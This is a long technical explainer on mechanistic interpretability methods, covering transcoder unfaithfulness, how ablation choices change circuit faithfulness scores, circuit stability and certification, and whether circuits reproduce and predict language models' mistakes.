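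The researchers built a tiny network by hand so that they knew its mechanism. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. In the first layer, four neurons detect the possible differences:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in the second layer adds these up, subtracts 1, and is active only if both pairs differ. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network.

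With a strong enough penalty on active features, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features as a lookup table and no second-layer features. Four of the eight activated on the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote the result directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would contain one step where the network has two.

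This happens because the penalty is smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when a separate feature writes to each. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature grows with its activation and with the length of the single vector formed by joining all its writing vectors end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. If an early feature can approximate what a later layer computes, training therefore favours that approximation.

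The evidence from real models is less direct because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows the true circuits in these models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all the contribution to the output, while in the per-layer version the contribution grew steadily with depth. Per-layer transcoders can also depart from the original mechanism.

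One reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test might be useful but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different procedures for multiplication can agree on every input. The reader's standard seems right for predicting failures, but the post did not include that test. Another reader objected that a single layer could have solved the toy problem, which is true but irrelevant because this network did not solve it that way.

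A third reader had tried one of the proposed remedies, a penalty that adds up the lengths for each layer separately, on a Qwen 3 model. The penalty barely changed how active features were distributed across layers.

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder version of the problem in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. The researchers accepted the risk because the cross-layer graph had shorter paths and fewer gaps. On one prompt, features carried 61% of the influence from input to output in the cross-layer version and 37% in the per-layer version.

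### Whether neurons would do instead

Using the model's own neurons would remove the need for a substitute, so there would be no reconstruction errors and no doubt about whether the units belong to the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

The same group then automated the reading of such graphs in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each neuron, ADAG calculates which words in the prompt activate it and which possible next words it promotes. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe each group. When Llama 3.1 8B was given questions about state capitals, ADAG recovered groups for the city, the state and the capital.

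Each description was scored by how well another language model could use it to predict a group's effects. For effects on the output, the predictions had an average correlation with the real values of 0.81 when a language model wrote the description and 0.65 when a person did. The comparison favours the language model because each of its descriptions was the best-scoring of several attempts.

ADAG also has the frozen-attention gap, because its calculation does not pass through queries and keys. It treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the prompt, so an edge describes a contribution at the current values and may not hold if those values change a lot. Neurons are also useful in a graph only if people can tell what they do. By Ameisen and colleagues' automatic measures, transcoder features were considerably easier to interpret than neurons.

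Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that neurons are so hard to read. The newsletter thezvi quotes his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

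Cammarata argues that researchers mistook generalisation for superposition. His main example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, though it has long been a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. In a language model, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

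Both the 90% figure and whether that last neuron has one job depend on how broadly one defines a job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the technical paper had not appeared when the essay came out.

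Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Some of the increase must come from better tools, since the model is the same, but the standard for counting a neuron as understood may also have changed.

Nanda also doubts that explaining most neurons would guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it is active together with one for socks. This matters for predicting failures because a description of each neuron's main role could miss a rare failure that depends on a secondary role or an unusual combination of neurons. Labelling MLP neurons would also not explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

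## Testing whether a circuit is what the model uses

Searches and attribution graphs only propose a circuit. Wang and colleagues held their name circuit to three standards, and most later tests are versions of these:

- Sufficiency: the circuit does the task on its own when everything outside it is ablated. The faithfulness score measures this.
- Completeness: the circuit leaves out nothing important.
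- Minimality: nothing in the circuit is idle.

A circuit can be sufficient for a task but incomplete, meaning that it omits components the model also uses. Suppose component C needs correct input from only one of A and B. A circuit made of just A and C can do the task without B. Ablating A and C in the full model destroys the behaviour, because C is gone. Researchers often report this result as "necessity", but it doesn't reveal that B is missing from the circuit. They can detect the omission only by removing A from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, but the full model still does the task using B.

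A complete circuit should therefore degrade in the same way as the full model. If *S* is the circuit, *M* is the full model and *K* is any set of the circuit's components, then:

$$m(S \setminus K) \approx m(M \setminus K)$$

The name circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only try a selection.

Testing minimality is similarly complicated, because a backup name mover looks idle until someone ablates the name movers. The test therefore checks whether removing each component matters once certain others are gone. Researchers who use automatic searches often report only the share of edges that a circuit keeps, which measures the circuit's size but not whether every edge contributes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

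### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with different ablations. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether to treat token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. The setting closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

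The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave their circuit a lower score than the other method would have.

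Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, which is a serious problem for using it to predict what the model will do with a particular prompt.

The choice of ablation also affects which edges a circuit needs. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing an edge's value with one from another prompt preserves them, and the circuit can omit the edge that carries them. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit must include that edge.

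This explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly on tiny transformers when it used values from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead defined it as the edges needed when using corrupted values, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

The right ablation therefore depends on the question. For the name task, replacing activations with zeros is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages is suitable for studying only how the model picks the name.

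### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Using one ablation consistently makes scores comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the better circuit comes out ahead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a paper from October 2026, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured two things for each circuit:

- *F*, the faithfulness score, is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. It is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so higher is better.
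- *Q* is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. For the year-completion task, known as Greater-Than, *Q* is instead how often the predicted year is later than the starting year.

If *B* is the circuit with the higher *Q* and *W* is the other, the score misranks the pair when:

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

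Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still read from the residual stream, and ablating everything else changes much of what the stream contains. A name mover might receive its usual signal from the S-inhibition heads while everything else it reads comes from an unrelated sentence. That combination of inputs never occurs in the intact model. A circuit can score well because its components happen to work on such inputs, even if another circuit reproduces the model's answers better.

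In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues built competing circuits by taking published circuits for four tasks and replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. This involved no search, so any misranking had to come from the scoring. In their second experiment, they ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared circuits found by the same method. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges, much as Edge Pruning does.

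The table shows the percentage of pairs that the score misranked. The columns give the ablation used to calculate the score, and the last four rows combine all four tasks.

| Circuits compared | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, names | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
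| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

With values from other prompts, the most common choice for these methods, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of the pairs that the discovery methods produced. Across all four methods, the misranking rate was only slightly lower with logit difference (16.4%) than with KL divergence (18.0%).

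Most of these mistakes made little difference, though. On average, the worse circuit matched the model's answer on 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points fewer prompts, or about one or two prompts in a hundred. Geng and colleagues counted any difference in *Q*, however small, so some of the misranking may be due to the particular 100 prompts they used.

The losses under zero ablation were much larger. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, so picking a circuit at random would have been slightly better. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher were worse by 25.5 points on average.

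But *Q* is itself open to question, because Geng and colleagues always measured it by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. If this resampling distorts a circuit's context, it distorts *Q* too. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that a score based on zero ablation disagrees with behaviour measured under resampling. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the two ablations test the circuit on different tasks, so neither ranking is simply the correct one.

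Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models built to contain known mechanisms, and one result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. In one model, the known circuit reproduced 99.9% of the model's answers. When they scored circuits using zero ablation, the scores ranked this circuit and edited versions of it in the wrong order in 71.7% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 61 points on average.

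### Restoring the missing context

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment, half of them from the models with known mechanisms. They required a difference in *Q* of at least 0.5 points and a misranking that appeared on both sets of prompts. They then did the following for each pair:

1. Group the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
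2. Pick some of these groups at random and restore their values from the intact model, wherever either circuit excludes them. Leave the other ablated connections as they were.
3. Score both circuits again and check whether the better one now comes first.
4. If it does, check that restoring the same connections also corrects the ranking on the second set of prompts.

The test used ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. At least one selection corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, and the typical successful selection at that size contained 17 connections into a single component.

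This is good evidence that the ablated context contributes to the problem, since the circuits did not change, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes. Each pair had up to 50 chances to succeed, so some corrections could be luck, although the check on new prompts makes this less likely. The same procedure might also reverse correct rankings, so the 96% figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which this happens.

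Restoration doesn't give a better score either. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored values may contain information the circuit could not compute on its own. A restored connection might carry part of the answer, in which case its source belongs in the circuit, or it might only keep a component's input within its normal range.

### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit that describes the model should not depend much on which examples the researcher chose. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues in which the circuits found by EAP-IG changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. If the wording changes but the behaviour does not, at least some of the selected edges probably reflect the wording.

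Anani and colleagues reduce this instability by repeating the search on random parts of the prompt set:

1. Delete each prompt with probability *p*.
2. Run any discovery method on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears in the circuit.
4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

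They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, every decision to include or exclude an edge holds for any prompt set within *r* edits of the original. An edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and the number of edits covered is:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula works because an edited prompt makes no difference in runs that delete it. With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the defaults for image models, one edit can affect at most 40% of runs. An edge that appeared in 95% of runs would therefore still appear in a majority, at least 55%. Two edits could affect 64% of runs and remove the majority, so *r* is 1. However, a new analysis with the same threshold would abstain on an edge that appeared in only 55% of runs, so the edge would keep its majority but might lose its place in the final circuit.

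To cover more edits, each run must delete more prompts. With the same threshold, deleting 90% of prompts in each run gives *r* = 5, and deleting 99% gives *r* = 59. The discovery method then has very few examples to work from unless the original set is large. Computing time is less of a problem because the runs can share most of their calculations. Anani and colleagues report that the full procedure takes about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary search.

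On GPT-2 small, certification made EAP-IG's circuits smaller without reducing their accuracy. On the name task, the smallest circuits to reach their best accuracy contained 12.9% of the model's edges with certification and 30% without. On Greater-Than, they contained 1% and 4%. Both versions reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the original kind.

The certificate covers a few edits to the prompt set, so it doesn't cover paraphrasing every prompt. It also doesn't show that the circuit is right, because certification will preserve a mistake that the discovery method makes on nearly every sample. Abstaining could also remove useful redundancy. If either of two edges is enough and the search keeps each about half the time, neither will reach the threshold and the certified circuit will omit both.

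A certified circuit can also be more accurate than the model, which makes it less useful for predicting the model's errors. On a harder version of the name task with unfamiliar prompts, GPT-2 small was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%.

### When different circuits are not different mechanisms

If circuits vary between runs, a difference between two circuits may not mean that the model works in two different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this with a copying task. The input is a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and the model should continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, which doesn't change the task.

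The study sampled words from four frequency bands and from a control set that mixed all four. For each of these five conditions, it ran ACDC on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

The results offer limited support for the idea that rare words have their own circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of all the edges that either contained, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

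Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on words from the other bands. If rare words had their own mechanism, a circuit for common words should do badly on them. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was similarly small in the other four models. The researchers call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised but do nearly the same job.

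Repeated searches within one band gave the same result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other circuits' samples as on its own. Many edges in any one circuit must therefore have workable substitutes.

The averages hide a difference in the largest model. Circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Some of the extra edges evidently help with rare words, but that doesn't make them a separate mechanism.

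### Testing the edges that differ

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges behind the apparent specialisation. They started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added one band's specific edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. They call the ratio of the two gains transfer efficiency:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

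A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the added edges raise accuracy equally on every band, and a value near 0 means that they raise it only on their own. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models.

These figures may overstate the case. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper elsewhere attributes that gap almost entirely to edges shared by at least three conditions. The researchers probably added all of a band's edges outside the core, including many that other bands also used. If so, high transfer would be much less surprising. The tests of complete circuits don't have this problem.

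In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, just as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weak evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because the best layer for copying was late in every model. At that point, the vector at the last position may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

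The most useful support comes from a control in which the mechanisms differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation test, which showed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. When the researchers ran their usual analysis on these six, transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

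The main result also held for a grammar task in which the model chose between "is" and "are", with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%. But all the evidence on frequency comes from Pythia models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC also does not distinguish between positions, so the tests could miss two mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common evaluation shortcut hides much of this variation. Researchers often keep all the outgoing edges of each component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one. In the largest model, the shared core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with this shortcut than with only the selected edges. A circuit that cannot do the task with only its selected edges may therefore appear almost perfect.

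### Which checks to run first

These results suggest the following order, which starts with checks that could make the later ones pointless.

1. Choose the ablation before the search and use it for scoring too. If the circuit is a set of edges, ablate edges, not whole components. Then score the circuit again with another ablation. A large change means that the circuit relies on information that one replacement preserves and the other destroys, so any claim about it should name the ablation.
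2. Repeat the search on at least three new samples of prompts, and on paraphrases. If the edges change, no single run gives a reliable list of parts, and it is safer to keep those that most runs select. This can be expensive: Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.
3. Test sufficiency on new prompts, looking at individual prompts as well as the average. A failure means that the circuit lacks an input it needs. Restoring ablated connections a few at a time can locate that input, but further tests must establish whether it carries part of the computation or only provides normal background.
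4. Test completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit's performance falls much further, it is missing a backup or an alternative route.
5. Test minimality only after completeness, because a component that looks idle may be a backup. If removing it still changes nothing once the components it might replace are gone, it probably doesn't belong in the circuit.
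6. When choosing between circuits of similar size, compare their answers with the model's on new prompts as well as their scores. If the two comparisons disagree, a higher score is not a good reason to prefer a circuit.
7. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, run each on the other's prompts. If both still work, their different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms. If only one transfers well, check whether it is simply the larger circuit.

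## Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes

Most tests of a circuit pool all prompts, which hides what happens on the ones the model gets wrong. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" above the correct answer, "Sara", but the name circuit on its own picks "Sara". Parts of the model outside the circuit must have made it favor "Courtney", so studying the circuit alone cannot explain the error. The three-step algorithm cannot explain it either, because it always outputs the correct name.

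Pooled scores barely drop when a circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model's choice 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors. Geng and colleagues used a pooled agreement rate to show that faithfulness misranks circuits, and that rate has the same weakness when errors are this rare.

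### Scoring successes and errors separately

The remedy is to calculate agreement with the model twice, once on the prompts it gets right and once on those it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{circuit's answer} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{model is right})$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{circuit's answer} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{model is wrong})$$

On an error, the circuit gets credit only for giving the same wrong answer as the model. These were the results on the name task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages:

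| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct choices matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that is always right reproduces 0% of the model's errors, and random guessing reproduces 50% on average. All four circuits did worse than random guessing because they usually gave the right name where the model did not. Edge Pruning's circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model does and reproduced the fewest errors. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most, but it contains about a fifth of the model's edges.

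The automatic searches were not rewarding correct answers. All three tried to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong.

Changing the ablation narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With replacement values taken from other prompts, the handmade circuit matched 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement on correct choices fell to 91.2%. Part of that improvement could come from the circuit making more mistakes of any kind. With replacement values trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, the four circuits matched only 8.1–44.0% of errors.

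### Whether rarity, weighting or near-ties explain the gap

If the model gets few of the search prompts wrong, the search might discard the parts that cause errors. The researchers tested this on tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark where the models err more often. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong. The circuit containing 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors, so the rarity of errors cannot fully explain the gap.

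The search might also give errors too little weight. On the name task, the researchers reran ACDC with half of the total weight on errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but about 7,600 fewer correct choices. A circuit found by searching on 500 errors and 500 successes performed similarly, matching 44.2% of errors and 91.4% of correct choices.

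A third possibility is that the model's errors are near-ties, where any small disturbance could flip the answer. If so, circuits should do just as badly on correct answers that the model only narrowly preferred. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a prompt the model answered correctly, matching the gap between its top two answers to within 0.1 logits.

Near-ties explain much of the gap on some science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct choices but only 46.7% of the narrow correct choices, fewer than the 54.9% of errors it matched. Gemma's circuits on the easier science questions still had gaps of 15–21 percentage points at several sizes. Near-ties explain very little on the name task, where the handmade circuit matched 94.9% of the narrow correct choices but 14.8% of the errors paired with them.

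Some of what circuits lose may be a simple bias in the output. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, adding a fitted constant to the score of each possible answer raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct choices. This correction doesn't identify which components produce the bias.

### An exception on Python documentation

Not every circuit has this gap. In the documentation task, a small attention-only model reads a Python function's definition and an unfinished description of its arguments, then has to choose the next argument from 14 candidates. It got 35% of the test prompts wrong. The 500-edge circuit that EAP-IG found matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct choices when the researchers replaced everything else with average activations.

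Matching 69.4% of errors is much harder here than on the name task because there are 14 candidates. The circuit evidently contains much of what causes the model's errors, but it is still a mediocre copy of the model, since it also misses about a third of the correct choices.

A small gap can be misleading, though. The handmade circuit for this task had a gap of 41.3 points with averages and 8.2 points with values from other prompts. The gap shrank mainly because the circuit's agreement on correct choices dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%, while its agreement on errors barely changed.

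### Restoring what the name circuit left out

If the missing errors come from components outside the circuit, adding the right components should reproduce them. The researchers started from Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested those directly. The search score rose with each error reproduced, fell for large additions, and fell sharply if agreement on correct choices dropped by more than half a percentage point.

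The final version added 63 head-position pairs, which more than tripled the size of the circuit. The researchers then tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong:

| Circuit | Errors matched | Correct choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Original, with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

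The additions reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct choices. The last row tests whether a general bias towards the wrong name would have worked as well, and it did much worse. Adding random heads in the same arrangement reproduced a median of 29.3% of errors and a maximum of 41.3%. Any addition brings a circuit closer to the full model, but these 63 were clearly better than most.

The improvement also held when the ablation used values from other prompts: agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct choices. On another 5,200 prompts, however, the loss on correct choices was 0.85 points, which exceeds the limit the researchers had set.

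The extended circuit is far from a reliable warning of the model's errors. It picks the wrong name on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, and the model errs on 169 of those (38%). The original circuit picks the wrong name on about 202 prompts, and the model errs on 32 of those (16%).

### Tracing one error

The restored heads show how "bone" could lead GPT-2 small to answer "Courtney":

1. Some of the added heads carry information from "bone" to later parts of the circuit.
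2. This changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney", and so what they send to the name movers.
3. The name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it to the output.

The mistake therefore comes from heads that were already in the circuit, once they receive information that the original circuit had ablated. To check this across all 137 recovered errors, the researchers inserted only the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of them.

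They tested the object's role by giving the added heads the information they would have picked up from "snack", while the rest of the circuit still ran on the original sentence. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through these heads, but the other 39 corrections must not have depended on them. The researchers do not know why a word such as "bone" causes the error.

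Earlier work also suggested that the object matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the name circuit on 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 sets of replacement values, and examined the ten cases where the circuit's output differed most from the model's. Six involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. After "Justin gave a kiss to", for example, the model correctly chose "Erica", while the circuit usually preferred "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The basketball cases fit that explanation less well, but both studies suggest that the circuit omits something about the object.

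A second group of errors involves the correct name's keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Five first-layer heads, acting at the position of the correct name, alter the keys that later heads use there. On one prompt, this makes a name mover attend less to "Katie", the right answer, and a negative name mover attend more to it. Both changes favour the wrong answer, "Vanessa". Inserting only the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

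### Building the circuit around the failure

Extending a circuit for correct answers is an indirect way to explain wrong ones, and it does not always work well. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes how Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a crude memorised rule, such as promoting results between 150 and 180. The researchers compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more of these neurons associated with them on average, which ruled out a shortage of rules as the cause of the errors. The neurons did support the right answer slightly less on the wrong sums, but a slight average difference is weak evidence about any particular sum.

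Researchers can instead start from the failure. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examines why models overlook arithmetic errors in worked solutions. It identifies "consistency heads", which respond to whether a calculation's result matches the final answer, so models can miss an error when the same wrong number appears in both places. Patching a few of these heads made four small models better at detecting such errors.

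Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, built a whole circuit in this way. They studied anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Their 100 factual questions each had nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. Before the question, a sentence about a slot machine contained one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

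Anchors lowered the logit difference between the right option and the anchor's option in all four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average drop ranged from 0.12 to 7.10 logits. The size of the drop did not always correlate strongly with how far the model's overall estimate moved. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for high anchors in the base Llama model but only 0.18 in its instruction-tuned version.

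To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's edges at their normal values, and replaced all the others with values from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries all of the anchor number's influence, the answer scores should match those from a normal run of the control prompt. Averaged over circuit sizes, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 0.915–0.971 of the gap between the two prompts, compared with 0.250–0.328 for random edges.

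Those averages overstate how well the small circuits perform. Like MIB's scores, they give most weight to large circuits. The researchers also capped every score at 1, so overshooting counted as perfect. For circuits with 5% of the edges, recovery ranged from 0.41 to 1.07.

This design has an advantage over the name circuit because its two prompts differ only in the number, so the search directly targets the parts that the irrelevant information affects. But the researchers have to know about the failure beforehand, and they tested only the average gap. An anchor could cut the right option's lead from 5 logits to 1 without changing the answer. The study does not report whether the circuits reproduce the model's choice on the questions where the anchor did change it, which separate agreement scores would measure.

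The circuits for low and high anchors were closely related. When each contained 5% of the model's edges, they shared about two thirds of those edges. Averaged over circuit sizes, each circuit recovered at least 93% of the gap for the other kind of anchor. Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. On low anchors, a circuit with 5% of the edges recovered 91.7% of the gap in the base Qwen model, but only 29.1% when the researchers chose the edges using the instruction-tuned version.

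The effect's location also varied between model families. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) had used patching on the instruction-tuned Llama model and found the effect mainly in early layers. Owusu and colleagues' results for Llama broadly agree, but in Qwen the most important edges started in the middle and late layers.

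## Predicting wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit that reproduces known mistakes may not help predict new ones. Predictions would be most useful under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those researchers used to develop their method, because models tend to make more errors on such inputs and few labelled examples are available to learn from.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can predict errors on unfamiliar ones. A poster about the work gives the example of an algebra question with four options. The model picked the right answer, 4, when the options had the labels A to D, but picked 6 when only the labels changed, to Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

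### How to test a prediction

A fair test has five steps:

1. Find the mechanism on familiar inputs, most of which the model answers correctly.
2. Freeze every choice made along the way, such as the layer, the component and the threshold for a warning.
3. Change the inputs in a way that leaves the correct procedure the same, for example by relabelling the options.
4. Give each new answer a warning score before checking whether it is right.
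5. Score the same answers using the model's confidence and an ordinary probe, and compare the results.

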